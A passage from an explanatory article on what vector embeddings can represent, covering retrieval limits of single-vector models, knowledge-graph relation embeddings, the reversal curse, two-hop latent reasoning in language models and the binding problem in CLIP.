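| Promptriever | single-vector | 54.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | single-vector | 33.7% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | single-vector | 19.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | multi-vector | 83.5% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | keywords | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.6% |

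Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that keeps a vector for each token, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it had the 46 profiles in its prompt. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword-matching method, fell by almost 90%, to below that of most of the single-vector models.

To test whether unfamiliar data explained the failures, Weller and colleagues trained a single-vector model on similar questions about other items. Its recall@10 rose from almost nothing to 2.8% at best. When they trained it on the test questions, recall@2 reached 96.5% with 1,024 dimensions and 85.5% with 32. They concluded that the task is intrinsically hard for single vectors, but the results from training on the test questions also show that fairly small vectors can solve most of LIMIT.

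### Vectors that exist and vectors that training finds

A model may fail because its vectors have too few dimensions for any arrangement to work, or because training doesn't find an arrangement that would work. Adding dimensions fixes the first problem but may not help with the second.

For two right answers per query, the theory rules out the first explanation at any practical size. The free-vector experiment by Weller and colleagues overestimated how well training finds suitable vectors and underestimated what the geometry allows. It stalled at 10 documents in four dimensions, where suitable vectors exist for any number of documents. Weller and colleagues had trained with InfoNCE, which makes each query's right documents compete with all the others for a share of probability. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid objective, which judges each query and document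 separately as a match or a mismatch, much as word2vec does with pairs of words. Training then succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The curve that Weller and colleagues extrapolated therefore mostly reflected their training method.

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S. Agarwal et al., 2026) also uses the 2k + 1 result to argue that dimension alone can't explain the scores on LIMIT.

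Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two explanations on 20 datasets. They froze the document vectors from an existing model and, for each query, searched for a vector that ranked its right answers first. The recall of these fitted queries is a lower bound on the best recall the document vectors allow. It was above 95% on 17 of the 20 test sets, both for a small 768-dimensional model and for the larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The lowest score, 49% for the small model, was on a set of coronavirus questions with about 500 right answers each, which fits the theory that large sets are hard to select.

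They then fine-tuned the query encoders on part of the queries and tested them on the rest. Recall here is the share of the first k results that are right, where k is the number of right answers. BRIGHT is a collection of 12 datasets in which finding the right document takes some reasoning.

| Dataset | Model | Training queries | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 1.000 | 0.068 |
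| LIMIT | GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| BRIGHT (average) | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.982 | 0.245 |
| BRIGHT (average) | GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The LIMIT result is the clearest, because every profile that answers a new question also answers a training question. The single-vector model learned where to point the vector for each of the 700 training questions but, unlike the multi-vector model, didn't learn a rule that worked for the other 300.

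The results on BRIGHT are weaker evidence against single vectors. Each dataset had only 53 to 135 training queries, so poor generalisation is unsurprising, and the multi-vector model, a smaller network, did even worse. Even random document vectors would have high capacity when queries have few right answers. High capacity rules out dimension as the cause of a failure, but it doesn't show that the vectors are arranged in a way a model could learn to use. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning method partly explains the gap and that better encoders may exist.

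To show that learning can be the obstacle even in principle, they built a search task around parity (whether a count is odd or even). Each document has a code of 0s and 1s, and a hidden rule turns a query's keywords into a code of the same length. For example, the first digit might be 1 if the query contains exactly one of "waterproof" and "insulated", with the same rule for "insulated" and "lightweight" in the second digit and "waterproof" and "lightweight" in the third. A query for a waterproof insulated jacket then gets the code 011, and one for a waterproof lightweight jacket gets 110. Changing one word changes two of the three digits, so similar queries can need very different documents.

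A simple query encoder can do this task perfectly. If document and query codes both use +1 for each 0 and −1 for each 1, the dot product of two codes is their length minus twice the number of digits on which they differ, so the documents with the closest codes score highest. A small network with one layer of ReLUs can compute the parities.

Learning the rule is hard for a method that uses only averages over its training data. If a digit depends on the parity of ten hidden keywords, it is 1 for half of the queries that contain "waterproof" and for half of those that don't. The same is true of every other combination of keywords, so averages reveal nothing about the rule until the learner tests exactly the right ten. Wikum and colleagues prove that the number of measurements such a learner needs to do even slightly better than random grows exponentially with the number of keywords. This result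 applies to the gradient methods that train neural networks, under certain conditions on precision and batch size.

The barrier doesn't apply to every learner. Parity rules are linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so a program that can examine individual examples quickly recovers the rule from about twice as many queries as there are keywords. The task is also artificial, as Wikum and colleagues say, so their result proves that such obstacles can exist but not that they cause the failures on real data.

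Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, prove limits of both kinds for a related task, in which the training data are comparisons such as "i is closer to j than to k". First, some sets of comparisons can be satisfied perfectly in D dimensions, but no embedding with less than a certain fraction of D dimensions satisfies much more than half of them, which random points on a line would also do. Second, even when points on a line could satisfy nearly all the comparisons, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to satisfy appreciably more than half, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. That conjecture is an unproved assumption about which problems are hard to solve approximately. The first result uses random comparisons, and real data usually have more structure for a small embedding to exploit.

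### One vector for each token

Multi-vector models such as ColBERT keep a vector for each token of the query and of the document. Each query vector finds the document vector with which it has the highest dot product, and the score is the average of these best matches:

score(Q, D) = (1/|Q|) × the sum, over each q in Q, of the highest q · p for any p in D.

This suits LIMIT well. For "Who likes quokkas?", the vector for "quokkas" only has to match the same word in a profile, whatever else that person likes. A single vector for the whole profile has to represent dozens of unrelated likes so that a question about any one of them retrieves the profile.

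Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, proved that the benefit of extra vectors doesn't come only from containing more numbers. For some collections with at most m vectors per document, single vectors need a dimension of at least about m raised to a power proportional to 1/ε to reproduce the scores to within an error ε. But a search engine only needs to rank documents correctly. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, showed that single vectors of modest size can rank Jayaram's example correctly, and gave another example in which ranking itself is hard for single vectors.

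In their example, a query has m conditions, and a document can satisfy each one in several ways. A shopper might want a shirt that is red or blue, and also cotton or linen. A multi-vector model can use one query vector for each condition. It takes the highest match for each condition, which works as the "or" because one satisfactory option is enough. It then adds these matches across conditions, which works as the "and" because a document that fails any condition loses part of its score. The total size of the vectors grows only as a power of m, whereas single vectors that rank every document correctly need a dimension that grows exponentially with m.

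The theorem is about growth and has little bearing on systems of today's size, because its construction contains a constant of 17⁶, about 24 million. Even with two conditions, its vectors would have about 770 million coordinates. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a practical test, ANDOR, with 50,000 invented products and queries of this kind. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times higher than single-vector ones before fine-tuning and about twice as high after it. The gap remained in Jina Embeddings v4, a single network trained jointly to produce both kinds of embedding.

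Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a limit of single vectors rather than of training. Jina's shared training makes that more plausible, but the 2k + 1 result applies to ANDOR too. If ANDOR's queries have few right answers, there are single vectors that rank those answers correctly. The gap could then come from how hard it is to learn an encoder for "and" and "or", or from the small margins.

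### When many next words are right

A language model solves the same selection problem each time it predicts a word. Its last hidden state acts as the query, the output vectors of the vocabulary act as the documents, and the plausible next words are the set it should select. After "She was born in the month of", the names of the twelve months should get similar probabilities, and nearly all other words should get almost none.

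*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves that representing every possible set of k equally likely next words takes a hidden state of 2k dimensions. The same geometry let any pair of documents score highest in four dimensions, but here the right words must also have equal scores. With 3,584 dimensions, Qwen2.5-7B could therefore represent any set of up to 1,792 words. If the hidden state is slightly wrong, as it is in any real model, the requirement grows to roughly a constant times k log(V/k), where V is the size of the vocabulary. For 100 words out of Qwen's 152,064, k log(V/k) is about 730.

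Contexts with several possible next words are also harder to learn. Each training example shows only one of those words, so a model needs many examples to discover the whole set, and the random variation in which word appears adds noise to its estimates. Zucchet and colleagues also find that a network of a given size can store only about 1/k as many contexts with k possible next words as contexts with one.

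They tested these predictions on small transformers trained on artificial text with known probabilities. Among contexts equally common in training, the models did worse on the more ambiguous ones, and they gave too much probability to words that could never come next. Using a larger hidden state improved results on the ambiguous contexts and barely changed them on the predictable ones, as did training on the true probabilities instead of single sampled words. The same models were therefore limited both by the size of the vector and by how they learned.

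Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so to test a real model, OLMo-2 1B, the researchers used the predictions of the larger OLMo-2 13B as a substitute. The two models disagreed more in ambiguous contexts, as expected, but the pattern was less clean. Some rare contexts were easy for both models because the next word could be copied from earlier in the text. The larger model is also an imperfect standard, since it presumably has the same difficulty with ambiguity to a lesser degree.

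## Relating entities and chaining facts

Many facts connect two entities, and two such facts can imply a third. If Alice works for Cardiff University and the university is in Cardiff, she probably lives in Cardiff. Knowledge graphs are databases that store these facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, like (Alice, works for, Cardiff University). They are never complete, and researchers learn vectors for the entities mainly to guess the missing triples. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, give the example of Peter Jackson, who directed *The Fellowship of the Ring*. If sequels in the graph usually have the same director as the first film, he probably directed *The Two Towers* too. To make such guesses, a model only has to score plausible triples above implausible ones, which can take far fewer dimensions than the exact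 readouts of identity and order that Quigley studied.

### A relation as a shift

TransE, which Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, gives each relation a vector of its own and aims for

head + relation ≈ tail.

Word2vec's training produces shifts like the one from "man" to "king" as a side effect, whereas TransE trains for them directly. *Leveraging Lexical Resources for Learning Entity Embeddings in Multi-Relational Data* (2016) describes the procedure. For each true triple, training makes a false one by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity. It then reduces the penalty

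max(0, γ + d(true) − d(false)),

where d is the distance between head + relation and the tail, and γ is a margin. With γ = 1, a true triple that misses by 0.3 and a false one that misses by 0.9 cost 0.4. Once the false triple misses by 1.3 or more, the cost is zero. All entity vectors must have length 1, because otherwise the model could lower the penalty simply by making them longer.

*Knowledge Representation in Graphs using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) follows a chain of relations by adding their vectors to the starting entity's vector and looking for the entity whose vector is nearest the sum.

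The scheme fails on some very common relations, such as "is married to". Suppose, ignoring the rule about length, that Ann is at (2, 1) and her husband Bob is at (3, 5). The shift from Ann to Bob is (1, 4), and the shift from Bob to Ann is (−1, −4). The relation needs one vector for both, and the best compromise is (0, 0), which makes each person the closest match for their own spouse.

Relations with several right answers cause a similar collapse. If Belgium is at (0, 0) and "has citizen" is (2, 1), then the footballers Kevin De Bruyne, Jérémy Doku and Thibaut Courtois should all be at (2, 1). In TransE they only have to be close to that point, but small differences in position then have to encode everything that distinguishes the three players.

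Adding relation vectors also ignores their order. Suppose "mother" is (1, 2), "brother" is (3, 0), and Ann is at (0, 0). Her mother is then at (1, 2), and her mother's brother, who is her uncle, is at (4, 2). Her brother is at (3, 0), and adding "mother" to his position also gives (4, 2). But Ann's brother's mother is Ann's own mother, so the model has to use one point for both her mother and her uncle, or else shrink the "brother" vector to zero.

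### A relation as a region

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert suggested representing a relation as a region instead of a shift. A triple counts as true if the head's coordinates followed by the tail's coordinates form a vector that falls inside the relation's region. A rule then corresponds to one region lying inside another. For example, the model has captured the rule about Alice if every pair of person and place connected by "works for" followed by "located in" lies inside the region for "lives in".

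In his 2026 keynote talk, *Geometric Representations of Relational Knowledge for Neuro-symbolic Reasoning*, Schockaert says it is usually clear how to make regions capture a given rule, but hard to avoid capturing other rules that don't follow from it. He and his colleagues have mostly studied models that compare each coordinate of the head with the same coordinate of the tail, using a two-dimensional region for each pair.

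The simplest such region is a band, in which tail minus head must fall between two limits. Bands let a relation have several right answers. They can also represent hierarchies, since the band for "mother" can lie inside a wider band for "parent". To chain two relations, the model adds their lower limits and their upper limits, so the order still makes no difference.

Adding limits on the head and the tail turns the band into a hexagon, which can represent chains of relations where order matters. Suppose one coordinate is between 0 and 1 for people, between 2 and 3 for employers and between 4 and 5 for places. "Works for" accepts heads from 0 to 1 and tails from 2 to 3, and "located in" accepts heads from 2 to 3 and tails from 4 to 5. "Works for" followed by "located in" connects people to places. The reverse order connects no entities, because "located in" ends at places and "works for" doesn't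 accept places as heads.

Hexagons still can't represent marriage correctly, because any hexagon that contains both (Ann, Bob) and (Bob, Ann) also contains (Ann, Ann), which makes Ann married to herself. *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* (Charpenay and Schockaert, 2024) solves this by also limiting the sum of the two coordinates, which gives an octagon. If Ann is at 1 and Bob is at −1, the coordinates sum to 0 for both marriages and to 2 for (Ann, Ann), so an upper limit of 1 keeps the marriages and excludes (Ann, Ann).

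Octagons can provably capture some sets of rules exactly, without also capturing rules that don't follow from them. In each rule, a chain of relations must imply a single relation between its two ends, and no relation may occur twice. "Mother, then brother, implies uncle" qualifies, but "father, then father, implies grandfather" doesn't because "father" occurs twice. Every rule that follows from the set must also meet these conditions, apart from trivial ones.

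That excludes much of ordinary family knowledge, and in 2026 Charpenay and Schockaert proved that no convex shape, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, removes the limit. Their proof uses rules built from one basic relation, such as "reports to". Suppose relation A holds after one or three steps of "reports to", and B after two or three. C holds after one step, after any two As in a row, and after any two Bs in a row. Two As make 2, 4 or 6 steps and two Bs make 4, 5 or 6, so the rules imply C for 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 steps but not for 3.

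If the shifts for two steps and four steps are both inside C's band, the shift for three steps must be inside too, because it is halfway between them. The theorem extends this to every model whose regions are convex in each coordinate. Such a model will infer C after three steps, although nothing in the rules supports it.

Some models escape this limit by restricting how many steps of inference they have to get right. Pavlovic, Sallinger and Schockaert (2024), in *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings*, compare different coordinates of the two entities. In their scheme, "works for" might hold when the head's first coordinate is at most the tail's second, and "located in" when the head's second is at most the tail's third. For Alice, the university and Cardiff, this gives

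Alice₁ ≤ University₂ ≤ Cardiff₃.

If "lives in" holds when the head's first coordinate is at most the tail's third, the rule about Alice follows. In the reverse order, the two conditions involve different coordinates of the middle entity, so they can't be chained.

For any set of such chain rules and any number of steps m, some arrangement of these comparisons captures exactly what follows within m steps. The team also showed that a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each entity's vector from those of its neighbours, could in principle produce suitable entity vectors from random starting values. After m rounds, the vectors make every triple that follows within m steps true, and with enough dimensions the chance that they make any other given triple true can be as small as desired. Two other approaches give similar guarantees. One uses regions made of several separate lines, and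 the other uses different regions for building the vectors and for reading them.

These results prove that suitable vectors exist, but Schockaert warns that the constructions typically need unrealistically many dimensions and sometimes depend on tiny differences between coordinates. The polynomial arrangement for selecting pairs of documents has the same weakness. In practice, simple models like TransE often beat more elaborate ones, partly because a single example is enough to estimate a shift. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert point out that with fewer dimensions, a model captures more regularities but also makes more unwarranted inferences, while with too many, it can store the graph without predicting any new facts.

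### Relations inside a language model

A language model has no separate vector for "works for", so researchers looked for relations in how its hidden states change between layers. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether one affine map per relation could replace the model's calculation. For example, a map for "plays the instrument" should take the hidden state at "Miles Davis" to the vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". They measured how often the map's answer matched that of GPT-J, an open model from 2021.

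The map beat random guessing for nearly every relation and predicted the model's answers well for many. Only adding a fixed vector, as TransE does, worked poorly because the entity's vector also had to be transformed. For some relations, no linear method worked well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The model must therefore use some nonlinear calculation for such relations. This early evidence comes from one small family of methods, but it shows that relations vary greatly in how simply a model stores them.

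### Why "A is B" doesn't give "B is A"

A shift works in both directions, so if head + relation gives the tail, then tail − relation gives the head, at least when each tail has only one head. Language models don't automatically learn facts in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on facts about invented celebrities. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the experiment, some facts always gave the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always gave the description first. When a prompt began with the half that had always come second, the right completion was no more likely than a random one.

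The training objective may explain this. When a sentence names Daphne Barrington before the film, a model trained to predict the next word learns to turn the hidden state at her name into a high score for the film. The sentence doesn't train it to do the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing training objectives. GLM, which learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama, trained only to predict the next word, scored 0%. A method of fine-tuning Llama in both directions raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

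More data alone doesn't solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare, so even trillions of words contain many facts only a few times and in one order. They train on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Compared with standard training, this produced models that did far better on reversed questions when given the same amount of computation, and better on standard tests when given the same amount of text. The failure therefore comes from how a model learns a fact, and training differently on the same text largely removes it.

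### Two facts in one step

Answering a two-hop question takes two facts in sequence. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the model must find the spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. The spouse is the bridge entity, which the question never names. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes a chain of k hops as a sequence of functions, applying each relation to the previous result, and notes that a model might instead have learned the combined relation as a single fact.

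Real-world questions are hard to interpret as tests of chaining because a model may reach the right answer without combining the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because that phrase often appears in texts about her, so the researchers leave out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

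Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by using invented people. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about 693 chains of a person, a spouse and a birthplace, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the chains, the models also saw the two-hop question and its answer. On the other 243, they recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when allowed to write down the intermediate step, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

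One possible reason was where the model stored the facts. A transformer's layers run in order, so a model can't use a fact stored in layer 10 if it only identifies the spouse in layer 20. But if the model stored facts at random depths, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers also tried training the first facts into Llama's early layers and the second facts into later ones. That didn't help, and neither did rewarding the model for representing the spouse in its hidden states.

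The models could, however, combine two new facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes answer questions about the history of her favourite language. It recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. That is well above chance, but less than a third of what it would have scored if it had combined the facts reliably.

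### Why the second lookup fails

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learns incompatible representations of the bridge entity as the answer in one fact and the subject of another. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns a vector suited to producing the word "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to look up a birthplace starting from the word "Hay" in the text. A two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, requires the model to use the first vector for that lookup. When the model writes "Hay" before answering, the word re-enters the network as ordinary input and the mismatch disappears.

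Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned every fact, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. It eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in such questions, and fairly well when only the second had. When the second fact had only appeared alone, the model's accuracy stayed near chance.

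The first lookup was working. By layer 5, the hidden state identified the bridge entity, and after long training, replacing this hidden state with one for the same entity taken from a different fact did not change the answer. The problem was in the upper layers, which had learned to pass on an answer instead of looking one up. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, and a linear map reproduced almost perfectly what the upper layers did with it.

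Zhang and colleagues found two ways to greatly improve performance on the questions the model had been failing. One was to train the upper layers on single facts, presented as pairs of hidden states. The other was to use a looped transformer, which ran the same four layers twice, so that the layers that could look up facts received the bridge entity as input for a second lookup. The looped model generalised on all the types of question.

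Training data can also provide the missing practice, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the benefit was narrow. They trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The team then added two-hop statements about some of the people, in nine formats. In the best case, this raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people to 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2%. Three-hop accuracy never exceeded 2% for either group. The models seem to have learned combinations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts, although larger models may behave differently.

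Models may fail to chain facts even when the prompt states them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more. The prompts gave three people's birth years, then statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the models had to give Bob's birth year. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and this advantage mostly disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text. These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may learn the skill and recommends including reasoning examples early in training.

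### How far recent models get

Large models have improved quickly on this test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that combine real facts unlikely to appear together, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 + X, where X is the atomic number of technetium. The models had to answer immediately. He also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, which adds no information but gives the model more positions at which to calculate.

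| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Knowing the facts wasn't the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions and 96.8% of the chains when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated the chance that undetected reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores at slightly under 10%.

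By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could go further. Subramani gave 24 questions to it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and told them to answer with their first token. Four of the questions ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one Belgrade's airport is named after, and each version of the question starts further back in the chain.

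| Starting point | Steps to Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | none | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | its farthest-downstream capital | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | its longest river, then that capital | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | the city, its longest river, then that capital | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows, as it would if the model made a series of lookups, each with some chance of error. When some of the facts are fairly rare, Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The study is small and he chose the questions himself, but he made many of them up, so those are unlikely to have been in the training data. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, Astra scored 100% on a test of chained lookups with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5.

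Raschka discusses reports that Astra is a looped transformer, the design that solved the problem in Zhang and colleagues' small model. Subramani suspects that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts and can carry more information between passes than a written word could. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not looping. He finds this unconvincing because some specific mechanism must allow the extra lookups. The outside evidence can't yet settle the question, because Astra differs from Sol in more than its architecture.

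Two-hop failures are therefore weak evidence that vectors can't support chained inference. But models still do much better when they write out the steps. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, the best score for immediate answers was 60%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored over 95% when it could reason in writing. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that written steps cut failures to combine known facts by a factor of three to five.

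### When geometry shortens the chain

All these accounts assume that a model has to look up one fact after another. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe a case in which it doesn't. They contrast two ways of storing which entities are linked. In associative memory, the entities' vectors are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to one another, and a separate matrix W holds the links:

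score(u, v) = Φ(u) · W Φ(v).

Here Φ(u) is the vector for u, and the score is high only if training linked u and v directly. In geometric memory, the links are in the vectors themselves:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

A dot product can then be high for two entities that never appeared together but are a few links apart.

Take a path with three nodes, a–b–c, and a separate path d–e–f. A table of links has 1 for a and b, 1 for b and c, and 0 for a and c. Keeping only the strongest pattern in each path gives these vectors:

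| Node | Vector | Dot product with c |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.59, 0) | 0.35 |
| b | (0.84, 0) | 0.50 |
| d | (0, 0.59) | 0 |
| e | (0, 0.84) | 0 |

Training never linked a with c, but their score is now 0.35, while c scores 0 with everything on the other path. The model can find which path c is on with one dot product per candidate, without a chain of lookups. The same holds for longer paths because the strongest patterns in a table of direct links are also the strongest in a table of connections several links long.

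Researchers tested transformers on graphs with many separate paths of equal length leading out from one centre. Given the last node on a path, the model had to name the first node after the centre, which takes 6 to 10 lookups if it works backwards one link at a time. It was trained on every link but on the answers for only 75% of the paths. On the other paths, it reached up to 100% accuracy, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes.

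Learning this as a chain of lookups should have been extremely hard. A model that gets nine of ten lookups right still gives a wrong answer, so training gives no signal that it is close. When the team froze the vectors at random values, which forces associative storage, the models failed. In the models that succeeded, the vectors for the first and last nodes of the same path were close together, even when training included only the individual links and no questions about paths.

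The models had room to store every link separately, so it is unclear why they learned a geometry instead. On small graphs, gradient descent found the separate-storage solution in two steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry still emerged when the researchers switched off the training settings that discourage large or specialised weights. In a simpler two-layer network, they trace it to a tendency of ordinary training to strengthen the dominant patterns, but they leave the cause in transformers open.

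The result partly answers Venkatasubramanian's complaint that geometry gives little support for inference, since the model's geometry contains conclusions that were in no training example. But the inference is narrow. The graph had only one type of link, and on large graphs the model had to learn each link in both directions, or the reversal failure returned. Closeness alone can't distinguish a friend's enemy from an enemy's friend, the same difficulty TransE had with mothers and brothers. The 0.35 that connects a with c is also wrong if it is used to judge whether the two are directly linked. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe retrieval from geometric memory as approximate and warn that it may make a model invent associations.

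## Keeping track of which property belongs to which object in images and text

When a sentence or picture contains several objects, a model can recognise every property and still attach one to the wrong object, for example by reporting a blue square when the picture shows a red square and a blue circle. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the term binding for keeping each property with its object, and they call the difficulty of doing so the binding problem.

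Suppose a model represents a scene by adding up the vectors for its colors and shapes. Red is (1, 0, 0, 0), blue (0, 1, 0, 0), square (0, 0, 1, 0) and circle (0, 0, 0, 1). A red square and a blue circle add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do a red circle and a blue square. Longer vectors don't help, because a sum is the same in any order. Unlike the limits on linear readouts, this one can't be overcome by a more powerful readout such as a lookup table, because the two scenes have the same vector.

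In 1987, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's research group ran into the problem of keeping track of which property belongs to which object, as Bau (2024) recounts in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. If one group of neurons encodes x and another encodes y, together they can represent a point in the plane. But if they represent (1, 4) and (2, 3) at the same time, their combined activity is the same as for (1, 3) and (2, 4).

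### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed combining the vectors of properties that belong together with a tensor product, which multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. If red is (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1), each object's vector has four numbers, and a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the tensor product as one of several ways to encode objects.

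| Scene | red × square | red × circle | blue × square | blue × circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two scenes now differ, and a weighted sum can recover which colour belongs to which shape. To find the colour of the square in the first scene, a reader takes the two numbers that involve "square", which are 1 for red and 0 for blue. The result is exact only if the shape vectors are at right angles. If square and circle had a dot product of 0.3, the same calculation would return red plus 0.3 times blue.

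Tensor products need many dimensions. Two vectors of 3,584 numbers, the length that Qwen2.5-7B uses, have a tensor product of 12.8 million numbers. Adding a third property increases this to 46 billion, about 84 times the size of the model's whole embedding table.

Products of pairs are not always enough, either. Suppose one scene contains a big red square, a big blue circle, a small red circle and a small blue square, and a second scene contains the same objects with their sizes swapped. Both scenes contain every pairing of colour with shape, colour with size, and shape with size exactly once, so their two-way products are the same, and only a three-way product of colour, shape and size distinguishes them.

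Random directions can compress these tables, as they could for the documents in a search index. Suppose every possible object had a random vector of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions. In a scene with two objects, the score of an absent object would typically be within 0.04 of zero, compared with about 1 for an object that is present. With 50 objects, the typical error grows to 0.22, enough to cause occasional mistakes. One vector can therefore hold the bindings of a simple scene, but they become harder to read as the number of objects grows.

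### Why CLIP rarely needs word order

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a single-vector model for pictures and text. One network turns an image into a vector, another turns a caption into a vector of the same length, and the cosine between them measures how well they match. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and captions. At each step, the model has to match every image in a batch to its own caption and every caption to its own image. If s(i, j) is the scaled cosine of image i and caption j, the penalty for image i is

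−log [ e^s(i, i) / (sum over all captions j of e^s(i, j)) ].

Suppose the batch includes a photo of a horse eating grass, and the caption vectors ignore word order. If the other captions are about weddings and cars, the correct caption scores much higher than the rest and the penalty is close to zero. If the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", the two captions would tie, and the penalty would be at least log 2, or about 0.69. Web captions almost never include such a close alternative, so learning word order would barely reduce the penalty.

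In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue that high scores on standard image-caption collections don't show that a model has learned which property belongs to which object. They shuffled the words of the captions in two such collections and, separately, cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. Most models matched images to captions almost as well as before.

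They also built ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases in which a model must choose between a correct caption and a rearranged version of it. When the wrong caption swapped two objects' properties, describing a crouched cat and an open door as an open cat and a crouched door, CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Two other models, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88% and 87%. But BLIP was only slightly better than chance at relations expressed by verbs (56%), and it assigned "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% for a photo of a horse eating grass.

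They addressed this by adding very similar images and captions with rearranged words to the training batches. In a later comparison by other researchers, this raised CLIP's accuracy on ARO from 63% to 71% for attributes and from 63% to 81% for relations.

### Three tests that people find easy

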